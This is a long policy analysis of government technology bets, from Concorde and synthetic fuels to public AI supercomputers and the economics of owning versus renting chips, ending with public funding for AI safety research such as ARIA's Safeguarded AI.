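The American supersonic aircraft is the hardest case to classify. Congress stopped funding it before a prototype flew, which is by definition withdrawal of support. But if the test is whether a finished aircraft would have met its purpose, the case fits better under forecasting, because airlines and private backers had shown little interest by then.

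The evidence on fusion is thinner. The government withdrew support, paying only about 30% of what the 1998 date required. The National Ignition Facility's record suggests that the date would have slipped anyway, since its scientists had their laser and funding and still reached ignition ten years late. But a laser project is only weak evidence of how fast a tokamak programme would have progressed, so we can't rule out that Congress caused the whole delay.

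In Australia the verdict depends on whose promise one judges, because the Coalition dropped Labor's late-running plan and then overspent on its own.

Strategic Computing went through budget crises and changes of management, but Japan's project had steady funding and also failed in the market, so bad execution may not fully explain Strategic Computing's failure.

The vaccine programme counts as a success because its vaccines beat a standard that regulators had set before the trial results came in. It did not stop the virus spreading, which officials had also hoped it would do.

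### Patterns across the cases

Official forecasts of cost or date went wrong in every bet that got far enough to test them. Other forecasts went wrong less regularly.

Six of the seven cases led to a working product, but in three of those six, hardly anyone would buy it at a price that covered its cost. Concorde flew, the Great Plains plant turned coal into gas, and ICOT's machines made inferences in parallel. Motorists wanted fuel, but not at Unocal's price. The vaccines avoided this problem because they had no earlier product to compete with and the government gave them away. Broadband and chips already had millions of paying customers when governments stepped in, although Intel still doesn't have enough customers for its Ohio site.

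In the same three cases, the winning rival was an older product that got better or cheaper. Concorde lost to a larger subsonic jet, coal and shale to ordinary oil, and logic machines to ordinary microprocessors. Broadband is a partial fourth case, since low-orbit satellites overtook the high-orbit ones that Australia had bought. New technologies draw attention, and planners can easily compare them with the old technology as it is when they decide, without allowing for later improvements. The synthetic fuels task force avoided this mistake by assigning probabilities to future oil prices, but Congress ignored its work.

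Governments often overruled a better forecast of their own. British ministers overruled the Treasury's doubts about Concorde, and DARPA overruled its vision researchers' estimates. The Energy Department thought an early version of the 1980 fusion bill unrealistic, but Congress passed a very ambitious law anyway. Even the vaccine programme fits, since the Defense Department's chart pointed to March 2021 while the public target was January.

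This pattern is weaker than it looks, because any large department contains doubters and historians search the archives of failed projects for them. The doubters are sometimes wrong. In the 1970s nobody, including the World Bank, would pay for South Korea's plan to build up heavy industry and chemicals (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, 2024). The government went ahead, mainly because it wanted to make its own weapons, and the chosen industries raised their output and productivity and became more competitive abroad. Intel and Texas Instruments were wrong to turn down TSMC. A government that obeyed every doubter would have avoided Concorde but also missed some of the best bets.

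### Politics and the survival of weak projects

The best-known explanation of such failures blames politics. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines six American programmes: the supersonic transport, synthetic fuels, communications satellites, the space shuttle, solar cells and the breeder reactor, which is meant to make more nuclear fuel than it uses. Linda Cohen told Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only the satellites had repaid the money spent on them, though she also counted solar cells as a technical success. She called the other four failures because the government had learned that they probably would not work and had not changed them, rather than because they had lost money.

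Her clearest example is the breeder reactor. In the 1960s its planners expected electricity use to grow fast, uranium to be scarce and the conventional nuclear industry to boom. By 1975 all three forecasts had failed. The government still spent another eight years trying to build a demonstration reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, and as the estimated cost grew, it cut research that might have been useful later. Subcontractors all over the country had a share of the work, so many members of Congress had a reason to keep the project going. Cohen thought that scientists respond to the same incentive, because very large projects are harder to cut than small ones.

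In their book, Cohen and Noll concluded that, because of these pressures, "an effective, coherent national commercial r&d program has never been put in place" (quoted in Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle*). They found the same pressure in programmes that chose projects by competition. *Privatizing Public Research* (Cohen and Noll, 1995) describes a Pentagon scheme for technologies with both military and civilian uses. In 1994 companies proposed projects worth $8.5 billion. The law required competition, but Congress reserved more than a quarter of the scheme's budget that year for projects it named. The scheme's director got the reservations lifted only by paying for those projects out of other funds.

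The theory explains Clinch River well, but the cases here fit it less neatly. Congress cancelled the American supersonic aircraft and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, and it cut fusion research by about a third in a single year. Concorde survived more because its treaty had no exit clause and ministers feared being left behind than because of jobs in particular constituencies. The theory could still account for the cancellation of the American supersonic aircraft, since the sonic boom would probably have reached many more districts than the contracts did. But Cohen also uses politics to explain cancellation, arguing that funding for alternative energy collapsed once cheap oil had made voters lose interest. An explanation that covers both survival and cancellation needs to include the conditions that lead to each.

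*Congress, Constituency, And Jobs* argues that constituency politics decides which projects Congress keeps, above all when money is short. It compares the International Space Station with the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant physics experiment. Both ran into trouble in the early 1990s, when a spending cap meant that Congress could not pay for everything. Congress kept the station and abruptly cancelled the collider. This comparison is a small test of the argument because it covers only two projects.

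An older version of the theory fits more of the cases. *National Projects in Civilian Technology*, a 1984 article on the supersonic transport, nuclear power, synthetic fuels and supercomputers, attributes the projects' lack of planning and tortuous course to the American system of competing interests. This version predicts instability rather than survival, which matches the fusion budget and the rewriting of the rural broadband rules halfway through. Australia's change of network suggests that the problem is not only American.

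Politics is a good explanation for how long a bet lasts and how much it costs, but a weaker one for why the product did not sell. ICOT had none of the American programmes' budget trouble, yet its machines found no market.

### Whether governments let losers go

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik argue that some failures are healthy, because a government that backs uncertain ventures and never loses money is probably being too cautious. In their view, it does not have to pick winners consistently as long as it can stop backing losers. They mention Fundación Chile, a development body that had four successes, including salmon farming, which reportedly paid for all its other ventures. The American government, by contrast, kept backing Solyndra long after the company was clearly not viable. They recommend clear benchmarks, close monitoring and an agreed way to reverse course. Their view is very close to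 Cohen's definition of failure, and her account of politics explains why governments find it so hard to stop backing losers.

The United States lost about $1 billion on its supersonic airliner before Congress stopped the programme. Britain and France had no easy point at which to withdraw from Concorde, and they spent several times their original estimate on an aircraft that foreign airlines had refused to buy. Abandoning the synthetic fuels target in the 1980s saved the United States far more than stopping the airliner did. Cancelling failing projects therefore limits losses, but it does not produce successful ones. The United States cancelled the airliner, the shale plants and DARPA's robotic vehicle, and was left with no product to sell from any of them.

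The portfolio argument depends on an occasional very large success, and the vaccines may be one. The supersonic transport, the bad loan at Great Plains and Strategic Computing together cost the US government about $13 billion in 2020 prices. If each month saved was worth roughly $17.5 billion, public money that brought a vaccine forward by one month would have covered the cost of all three. The comparison is generous to governments, because Pfizer might have finished almost as soon without help and because nobody ran these programmes as one portfolio.

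Dropping apparent losers can also end a good project. In 2016 American officials doubted whether the National Ignition Facility could reach ignition as it then stood. A funder who applied the rule strictly would have closed it six years before it succeeded. It survived partly because the nuclear weapons programme also needed it. DARPA cut its speech research in the 1970s and later counted speech recognition among its best results. An official who wants to drop losers still has to forecast whether another year's funding will change the outcome.

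### The newer evidence for industrial policy

Juhász and colleagues also review research that is more favourable to industrial policy, meaning government efforts to change what an economy produces. They use a simple model to show that the poor performance of subsidised industries does not prove that subsidies fail, as earlier economists had concluded. If a well-meaning government gives the most help to the industries where markets work worst, those industries will still lag, because help is costly and the government will not remove the whole handicap. A corrupt government that subsidises its friends would produce the same correlation between subsidies and poor performance. The point also applies to a list of famous bets, since a government that steps in only where investors will not should expect many failures.

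Newer studies look for cases in which something outside the economy decided who got help:

- In the Second World War the American government paid for a huge research effort, and the places that received the money were still producing more inventions decades later.
- Spending on the Apollo moon programme raised local manufacturing output during the programme and after it.
- Finland had to pay war reparations to the Soviet Union in ships, locomotives and other complex goods. The towns that made them moved into related industries, and children there got more education and earned more.

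These results are serious evidence against the claim that such spending always fails, but the review also sets out their limits. The whole long-run effect of the wartime research came from the 5% of places that had been most inventive beforehand. British subsidies to poor regions created jobs without raising productivity. In a Japanese scheme of the 1980s to move high technology out of the big cities, companies with several plants added over six times as many jobs at plants outside the chosen areas as at those inside. South Korea was, according to the review, almost certainly an exceptional success. A study of steel policies across many countries found that in developing countries the industries that use steel exported less.

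A more serious difficulty for technology bets is that most of these studies test whether a policy moved investment, output or productivity in the intended direction, which is by their own account only part of success. Concorde would pass such a test, at least while the factories were busy. It failed because the aircraft was worth less than it cost, which these methods are not designed to measure.

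### The case against missions

Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2023) introduce *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*, a volume by critics of "missions", coordinated programmes with a set goal and usually a deadline. They object that politicians and agencies have interests of their own, that companies capture the money, that officials lack the information to plan well, and that nobody counts what else the money could have paid for. One chapter gathers 49 missions from the academic literature. Their originators called a third of them successful and 8% failures, and the rest were still running. None had a cost-benefit evaluation, and only about half had a deadline. Another chapter counts 654 mentions of evaluations in the annual reports of three Swedish agencies and finds that 84% of the mentions were positive and 4% critical.

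Those figures are good evidence that official claims of success deserve little trust, but they do not show that the missions failed, because a mission without an evaluation may still have succeeded. The volume's three detailed case studies do not settle the question either, because all three are of failures.

One contributor, Randall Holcombe, draws a distinction that fits the cases better. He separates engineering, which solves a problem, from entrepreneurship, which creates more value than it uses up, and he thinks governments can do only the engineering. Concorde and Great Plains both solved the engineering problem but used up more value than they created. The distinction also explains why the vaccine programme could work, since the government was the customer and the problem was almost entirely engineering.

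The success of Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine program, also counts against the critics, since it had a grand name, a deadline and central control. Critics can fairly answer that it was an experiment spread over six companies, with a trial to judge each. It also had a narrow technical goal, like the atomic bomb and moon landing projects, whereas modern missions aim at things like ending homelessness, which no single invention would achieve.

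Henrekson and colleagues prefer broad rules that let companies choose the projects, and other contributors suggest tax relief for research. The cases give this some support. The American tax credit for chip factories let companies choose the location and process and grew with their spending, and it has probably done more than the grants. Such relief helps less when companies foresee no profits. Few companies would have spent heavily on fusion in 1976 for a tax deduction, and in 2020 governments had no time to wait and see which companies would build vaccine factories.

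Cost-benefit analysis has also failed to stop bad bets, although critics of missions stress its absence. The synthetic fuels task force had a careful analysis with a negative result. The critics are right that Concorde's poor economics were clear early on, but ministers had been told so and went ahead.

Garcia Calvo and Hancké (2025) put less weight on governments in *When does industrial policy fail and when can it succeed?* They argue from European cases since the 1960s that a policy will fail if a country has neither companies able to use the help nor national arrangements for research, skills and finance that suit the policy's goal. If the country has one of these, the policy can try to supply the other. Taiwan fits, since in 1987 it had trained engineers and a research institute but no foundry company. China's targets for 2025 may fit too, if its chipmakers were too weak to use the money.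 But Britain had capable aircraft makers and still lost money on Concorde, so the two conditions are much better at predicting whether a country can make a product than whether anyone will want it.

### Whether private investors would have forecast better

Professional investors are poor at predicting which new companies will succeed. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) reports that about 55% of American start-ups first backed by venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and they produced about half of all the money that came back. Partners at one successful firm scored each company when they first invested, but the correlation between score and return was only 0.1, so the scores were almost useless as predictions.

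This looks much like Howell's finding that officials' rankings of grant applicants did not predict which would do better. In both cases the researchers saw only candidates that had already passed a first screening, and the remaining differences among them are hard to judge. Investors do better at the screening itself. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, followed more than 8,000 companies that one Chicago firm considered. About 10% of all of them later raised at least $10 million, compared with 15% of those the firm studied closely and rejected and 32% of those it backed. Raising money partly reflects other investors' opinions, and the firm's backing may have helped, so the difference due to foresight is probably smaller.

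Some apparent skill may be luck. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson report in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* that venture firms with early successes go on to do better. They found that the early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, and that firms did not keep choosing places and times well. Early success also gave firms access to later and larger deals.

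Private investors have a clearer advantage in how they stage their bets. Kerr and colleagues show that testing a project before funding it can make a losing bet worth taking. Their example is a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of paying $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. If a test had a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result raised the chance of success to 10%, an investor who spent the $110 only after a good result could pay up to $89 for the test without losing money on average. Venture firms run many such tests and abandon most of the companies. Exxon similarly left the Colony shale plant in 1982, more than three years before Congress voted to abolish the Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

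Companies in the seven cases judged well when they risked their own money on somebody else's product. Airlines would not commit to supersonic aircraft, and oil companies would not build synthetic fuel plants without guarantees. But companies judged their own projects no better than officials did. The private plants RAND studied cost about twice their research-stage estimates, and Intel built in Ohio without customers.

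A simple comparison of success rates would be unfair to both sides. Investors look for profit, but *The politics of commercial R&D programs* (1991) points out that a government should also count benefits to imitators and customers and harms such as pollution. Officials who back only what an investor would back will have a high success rate but change very little. Wallsten found signs of this in a sample of 513 firms that had applied in the early 1990s for the larger, second-stage grants of the American small business research programme. Among the firms listed on the stock market, each award of about $500,000 was associated with a cut of about $530,000 in the firm's own research spending. That result rests on 81 observations, but it agrees with Howell's finding that second-stage grants achieved little.

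## Public computing power for AI

Governments can bet on computing power for AI in stages, as venture investors do, by buying a few thousand chips and seeing who uses them before buying more. Developers train modern AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once, and need more to run the models for users. Few universities or small companies can afford this, so governments buy or borrow computing power and share it, often for free. Officials know the machines work, but they have to forecast how much researchers will use them, how long the chips will stay useful, what kind of computing people will need, and what renting the same computing power would cost.

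### The programmes in late 2026

The table draws on Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026) for the United States, Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (2026) and EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) for Britain, and Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) for the European Union.

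| Programme | Public money | Machines | Users so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| American research resource | $35 million over five years to run it | Existing ones, owned by agencies, universities and companies | About 900 research teams and educators |
| British AI Research Resource | £250 million for the first stage, over £1 billion more by 2030 | Two supercomputers | 414 projects at 43 universities, and some companies |
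| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million | One, about 50 times as powerful as the current national machine | None yet |
| EU gigafactories | About €10 billion planned, €1 billion of EU money committed | Up to seven sites, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips | None yet |

The American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, gives researchers access to computers that others already own. The National Science Foundation began it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the foundation is making it permanent, GovExec (2026) reported. A $35 million award pays for operations and coordination but cannot be used to buy computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The government would therefore lose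 little if its forecasts were wrong. But the programme relies on companies to keep contributing computing power, and they have more reason to sell it instead when chips are scarce.

Britain owns the supercomputers in its AI Research Resource (AIRR). The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI, in Bristol, and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn, in Cambridge. The science ministry promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 (DSIT 2026). In June 2026 the prime minister announced a £750 million addition that will combine established and novel chips, according to the UK government's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*.

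The Edinburgh supercomputer will serve all the sciences, including weather and aircraft research. The Conservative government promised about £800 million for it in 2023. Labour cancelled it in the summer of 2024, saying that the Conservatives had never properly allocated the money, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m* (2025). Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* reports that Labour restored the project ten months later. A news summary from that time, Particle.news' *UK Reinstates £750 Million Funding for Edinburgh Supercomputer*, gives early 2027 as the expected opening. In autumn 2026, the university's supercomputing centre, EPCC (2026), expected the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028. If the earlier date was official, the project slipped by a year after Labour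 restored the funding, so the cancellation does not explain that delay.

The EU has deployed 12 supercomputers and is setting up 19 "AI factories", which support small companies and start-ups (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). One of the supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). Gigafactories would be much larger. Private groups would finance and build them, and public bodies would help by promising to buy some of the computing time. The EU's promise cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match it (Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026). A further €4 billion from the EU depends on a budget for the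 years after 2027 that governments have not yet adopted.

The gigafactories are already late. EuroHPC, the joint body that buys Europe's supercomputers, had planned to open bidding in February 2026 or later (EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*). Bidding opened on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. No one had bid by 22 October, and officials extended the deadline to 3 December (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). They have since moved it to 4 February 2027 for one group of projects, so that governments can finish their budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026), and to 30 December for the other group, to give bidders more time (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, 2026). The lack of bids in October is weak evidence of low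 interest, because bidders often wait for the deadline. It is more worrying that some governments had not yet arranged their share of the money.

In 2024, India's government made a cheaper commitment by approving a programme that pays part of the price when researchers and start-ups rent chips from private companies.

### How much researchers will use

The consultancy London Economics evaluated the first stage of the British programme for the government. According to Salmon, it found that capacity had met demand, that the vast majority of users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and that about two-fifths said the machines had led to new products, services or other innovations. Demand has since begun to strain capacity, partly because a government venture fund now gives start-ups computing time.

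The evaluation is good evidence that the machines work and that researchers want them, but weaker evidence of their value, because the users paid nothing and had an interest in keeping the service. The statement that "capacity met demand" would also be true if the machines had been idle half the time. A companion report estimates that Britain's public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every pound, and EPCC cites £8 for the current national supercomputer. Both figures depend on how much of the research would have happened anyway on other machines, which nobody can observe.

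Another consultancy, Technopolis, forecast for the government that British demand for AI computing would grow from 33–40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. (A chip-hour here is one Nvidia H100 chip running for one hour.) The starting figure looks far too high. Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of demand, which would be at least 5 billion chip-hours a year. The two AIRR machines could supply only about 57 million a year if they ran continuously, and other national machines cannot plausibly make up the difference.

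The forecast growth in demand, about thirtyfold in five years, is more useful than the totals. At that rate, demand would roughly double every year, and even a twentyfold expansion by 2030 would leave the programme meeting a smaller share of it. But demand is hard to forecast when access is free, because researchers would ask for fewer hours if they had to pay. For the same reason, a queue for free computing time does not prove that the government should build more.

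### Chip life and the kind of computing

Chips lose value because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity. Before late 2025 most people in the industry expected rents for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, to fall steeply as its successors arrived. Financial analysts criticised companies for assuming that chips would last six years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that demand was instead so strong that customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases until 2028. The sceptics had underestimated how useful an old chip would be in a shortage, but they could still be right about chips bought later if there is a glut.

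The EU is also betting on the kind of computing that people will need. Training a very large model requires tens of thousands of chips working closely together in one place, which is a reason to build gigafactories. Finished models can run on much smaller and more scattered groups of machines. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the surge in demand in 2026 to running models, especially for AI agents and for making images and video. Technopolis found that references to AI had grown fastest in arts and humanities research, and it expects demand to be spread over many fields. Open Future argues that building such large sites before the demand exists will push European developers towards methods that need them.

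If the EU is wrong about training, it can still use the chips to run models. The extra networking and the large single sites would then be an avoidable expense, but not a complete loss.

### Memory prices and grid delays

AI chips need a lot of memory, which became scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that first-quarter contract prices for two common types of memory would be about four and five times what they were a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned purchases. Public buyers usually have a fixed budget, so they get a smaller machine when prices rise. If servers cost 25% more, a £750 million budget buys 20% fewer.

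Rising prices make Britain's twentyfold target harder to reach. The first stage cost £250 million. If Britain has to add 19 times as much computing power for a little over £1 billion, it must get nearly five times as much per pound as it did in the first stage. Newer chips will provide much of that gain, but they are the scarcest. Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, rented for $9.52 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to one index (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

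Electricity also threatens the schedules. According to Computer Weekly, the main part of Isambard-AI has 5,280 chips in a 5-megawatt facility, or a little under a kilowatt per chip. At that rate a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would need about 95 megawatts, and newer chips use more power. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports that the largest AI supercomputer planned in Britain may not have enough power until the next decade. EuroHPC expects gigafactories to start work within 18 months of selection, which is plausible only for sites that already have a grid connection or are about to get one. EuroHPC requires bidders to show that they will have enough power, so officials can at least check the forecast before they commit money.

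### Whether to own or rent

The cost of owning a chip for each hour that someone uses it is:

(purchase + running costs) ÷ (number of chips × hours in the machine's life × share of hours used)

The two AIRR machines provide a rough example. The first stage cost £250 million, and the UK government expects to have invested about £350 million in the machines by 2030. Some of the other £100 million may buy new equipment, but if it all covers running costs, they would be £20 million a year for five years. That annual figure is plausible, since electricity alone for the main part of Isambard-AI would cost about £9 million a year at full power and an assumed 20p per kilowatt-hour.

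The machines have 6,472 chips, which together could run for 283 million hours in five years. If the chips were never idle, each hour would cost £1.23, or about $1.60 at $1.30 to the pound. Interest of 3.5% a year on the purchase would add about 6%. The table shows how the cost per used hour changes with how long the machines last and the share of hours used.

| Share of hours used | Three-year life | Five-year life | Seven-year life |
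|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.63 | $1.78 | $1.42 |
| 70% | $3.38 | $2.29 | $1.83 |
| 50% | $4.74 | $3.21 | $2.56 |
| 30% | $7.90 | $5.35 | $4.26 |

In mid-October 2026 the H100, a chip of the same generation as Isambard-AI's, rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals, while its median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The lowest advertised price for Isambard-AI's own type of chip was $2.29 (GPUTable, *Live Cloud GPU Prices*). At $2.74, owning for five years is cheaper than renting if researchers use at least 59% of the hours. A government that buys a machine commits itself for years, so it has to forecast rental prices as well as consider today's use.

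| Rental price, starting at $2.74 | Five-year average | Use above which owning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 10% a year | $3.35 | 48% |
| Stays the same | $2.74 | 59% |
| Falls 20% a year | $1.84 | 87% |
| Falls 30% a year | $1.52 | Never |

Whether it makes more sense to buy chips or rent them can change quickly. SemiAnalysis put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, when a buyer would have needed 94% use to justify owning. By March 2026 the price was $2.35, and 68% was enough. Buying in 2025 would have looked like a mistake at first and a good decision a year later, though the October 2026 figure comes from a different index, so that comparison is rough.

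Low use weakens the case for owning chips only if the alternative is renting by the hour. A government that rents chips for a year also pays for the hours they sit idle. At $2.74 an hour and 70% use, it would pay $3.91 for each hour used, compared with $2.29 for owning. Renting by the hour avoids paying for idle time, but it was nearly impossible in early 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 chips, half the providers it asked were sold out.

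It makes sense for a government to own enough chips for steady use and rent more for busy periods. Britain may be moving that way, since the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) page added a call for cloud access in July.

### How the earlier cases apply

Airlines' options on Concorde were a poor guide to sales, and early interest in gigafactories could be too. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, but none of them committed anyone to spend money. Bidders must now show evidence of customers, which can be signed contracts or letters of intent. Officials should give the contracts much more weight. Unlike an unwanted Concorde, which had no other use, an unwanted supercomputer can be rented out.

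Cheap oil ruined synthetic fuel, and cheap rented computing power could likewise make a public supercomputer a waste of money. But a plant making fuel from coal had to sell it for about twenty years, while chips last perhaps five. A government that buys some chips every year or two also stakes only its latest purchase on any one price forecast.

Australia's choice between copper and fibre suggests how to divide a project into stages. Buildings and grid connections last for decades and take years to arrange, while chips age quickly and can arrive late. It therefore makes sense to secure the site and the power first and choose the chips as late as possible. In Edinburgh, work on the building began before the supplier was chosen. The comparison does not extend to the value of waiting, because fibre laid early stays useful, unlike chips bought early.

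In the 1980s, Japan and DARPA backed the wrong kind of machine. Britain's £750 million mixed system takes a similar but smaller risk by including novel chips, though its core of established hardware limits the damage if they fail. Ordinary GPUs can run almost any current AI method, so predicting the right kind of machine matters less now than it did when governments backed logic machines.

Under the EU's promise to buy computing time, as under the American contract with Pfizer, the public pays only once what it is buying exists. But seven gigafactories spread the risk poorly, because they would all depend on American chips, European customers and crowded electricity grids. They could all fail together, like several vaccines of one type. They also have no equivalent of a clinical trial to show whether they have worked.

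The Edinburgh cancellation and the EU's unadopted budget illustrate that support for these programmes is as fragile as it was for fusion. But a supercomputer takes two or three years to build, so it has to survive perhaps one change of government rather than five. The politics of location carry over from fusion more fully. EuroHPC JU wants up to seven gigafactories in at least seven member states, which helps win votes but may not put the sites where power is cheapest.

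Cost overruns are the least suitable measure of how well governments forecast public computing projects. Information technology projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample overran their budgets by 73% on average, but a government that buys standard chips with a fixed budget can avoid an overrun by buying fewer of them. Auditors should therefore compare the computing power delivered with the amount promised, as well as checking the spending.

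### Arguments for and against large purchases

Supporters' first argument is that public computing improves researchers' access. Salmon reports that national facilities supply just under a third of the computing British academics use, and private providers had little to rent in early 2026 at any price. Governments could instead give researchers money and let them choose a provider. This would work well in a normal market and would show how much researchers value computing compared with equipment or staff. In a shortage, though, hundreds of universities buying separately would get worse terms than one large buyer. A large public buyer also takes chips that companies would have used, so some of the gain to researchers is a loss to those companies.

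In Europe, the main argument for public computing power is independence. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), written on behalf of more than 3,000 companies, supports gigafactories so that European users do not depend solely on foreign providers. Open Future points out that the tender lets the large American cloud companies be the main early customers, and that its sovereignty rules may not cover the services they run there. The tender probably lets them in because European demand alone would not pay for the sites. Bidders must present a plan to find other customers over time, but a plan does not guarantee that they will.

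The chips will also come from American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners obtain them, according to El Derecho. A machine in Europe would keep working if a foreign cloud company cut off its customers, so ownership would give some protection, but only until the chips needed replacing.

Public machines could also help outsiders test AI for safety. Bruch lists interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers), security and trust among the American programme's goals. With their own computing power, academics can study models whose developers have published them, without a company's help. They still need the developer's permission to examine the most capable private models. Testing a finished model also takes far less computing than training one, so safety testing is a much better argument for machines like Isambard-AI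 than for gigafactories.

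## Public funding of AI safety research

Governments lend computers to people who test AI models, and they also pay for safety research. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Other researchers work on interpretability, measuring whether models have dangerous abilities, controlling systems that may not be aligned, and proving mathematically that software will stay within set limits. Companies do a lot of this work too, but they have less reason to pay for research that would mostly benefit their rivals and the public.

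### Who pays

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models, grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. In summer 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with £15 million (Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that alignment was "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

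By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first 60 grants (Griffin 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*).

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body modelled on DARPA, runs the other large British programme, Safeguarded AI.

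| Funder | What it pays for | Sum | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | Alignment Project | Over £27 million in the first round | First grants in February 2026 |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 |
| Canadian government | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Announced in 2024 |
| US National Science Foundation and private donors | Research on safe learning systems | $20 million | Announced in 2023 |
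| European Commission | Outside help in assessing the risks of advanced models | About €9 million | Tender in 2025 |

The Canadian institute and ARIA also contribute to the Alignment Project. Transformer reported that the White House called for similar funding a week before the project launched. American agencies often fund safety work within larger computing programmes, so the American total is hard to establish.

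Public bets on AI safety research are small. Britain's two programmes total about £86 million, including private money, or roughly a third of the funding for the first stage of its public AI computers. The main risk is that the research will arrive too late or duplicate what companies would have done anyway.

### The forecasts behind a grant programme

Grant funders seldom publish forecasts, but their decisions depend on at least four:

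- Which research directions will work.
- When models will have dangerous abilities, since a safeguard is worth much less if it arrives after the danger.
- Which research companies will do without public money.
- How many able researchers are available.

The last of these determines how much research extra money can buy. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time in one branch of interpretability. At an assumed £150,000 each, employing all of them would cost £15–30 million a year, about as much as the first round of the Alignment Project. If a government suddenly spent several times more, some of the money would bid up salaries or move people between safety jobs. The 800 applications suggest that more people want to enter the field, but they don't show how many could do good work.

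AI companies make forecasting harder because they are the researchers' main rivals, possible customers and, in OpenAI's case, sponsors. ARIA had this problem with its Safeguarded AI programme.

### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, the software engineer who first directed the programme, set out his plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He distrusted the usual ways of checking AI systems, in which testers ask a model a fixed list of questions and count the unsafe answers, or skilled people try to provoke it into doing something harmful. Both can reveal a problem, but neither can rule one out, because users will try things the testers did not.

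Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered a whole family of situations. For every starting condition in the family, the chance of an unsafe outcome would have to stay below a set limit, such as one in 10,000. If an AI system were to balance a power grid, for example, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the grid that includes uncertain things such as the weather. They also define harm precisely. In one of Dalrymple's examples, an AI system harms people only if they would have been unharmed had it done nothing.
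2. Developers train a controller so that its behaviour is easier to prove things about.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller keeps the risk below the limit in every condition that the model allows.
4. A simple program, which people have checked separately, tests the proof.
5. The operator uses the controller only if the proof passes.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". People don't have to trust the AI that found the proof, because a false proof would fail the check, but they do have to trust the model of the grid. The proof does not cover any kind of storm that the engineers leave out of the model.

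ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory (Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*) and £5.4 million for the first phase of applications (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). The largest single award, £18 million, would go to one organisation to adapt leading AI systems to write the models, find the proofs and train the controllers.

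Dalrymple hoped to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. He thought they might agree if the approach could protect the world from uncontrolled AI within 15 years and yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. The plan therefore depended on forecasts about politics and business as well as mathematics.

### Why ARIA changed the plan

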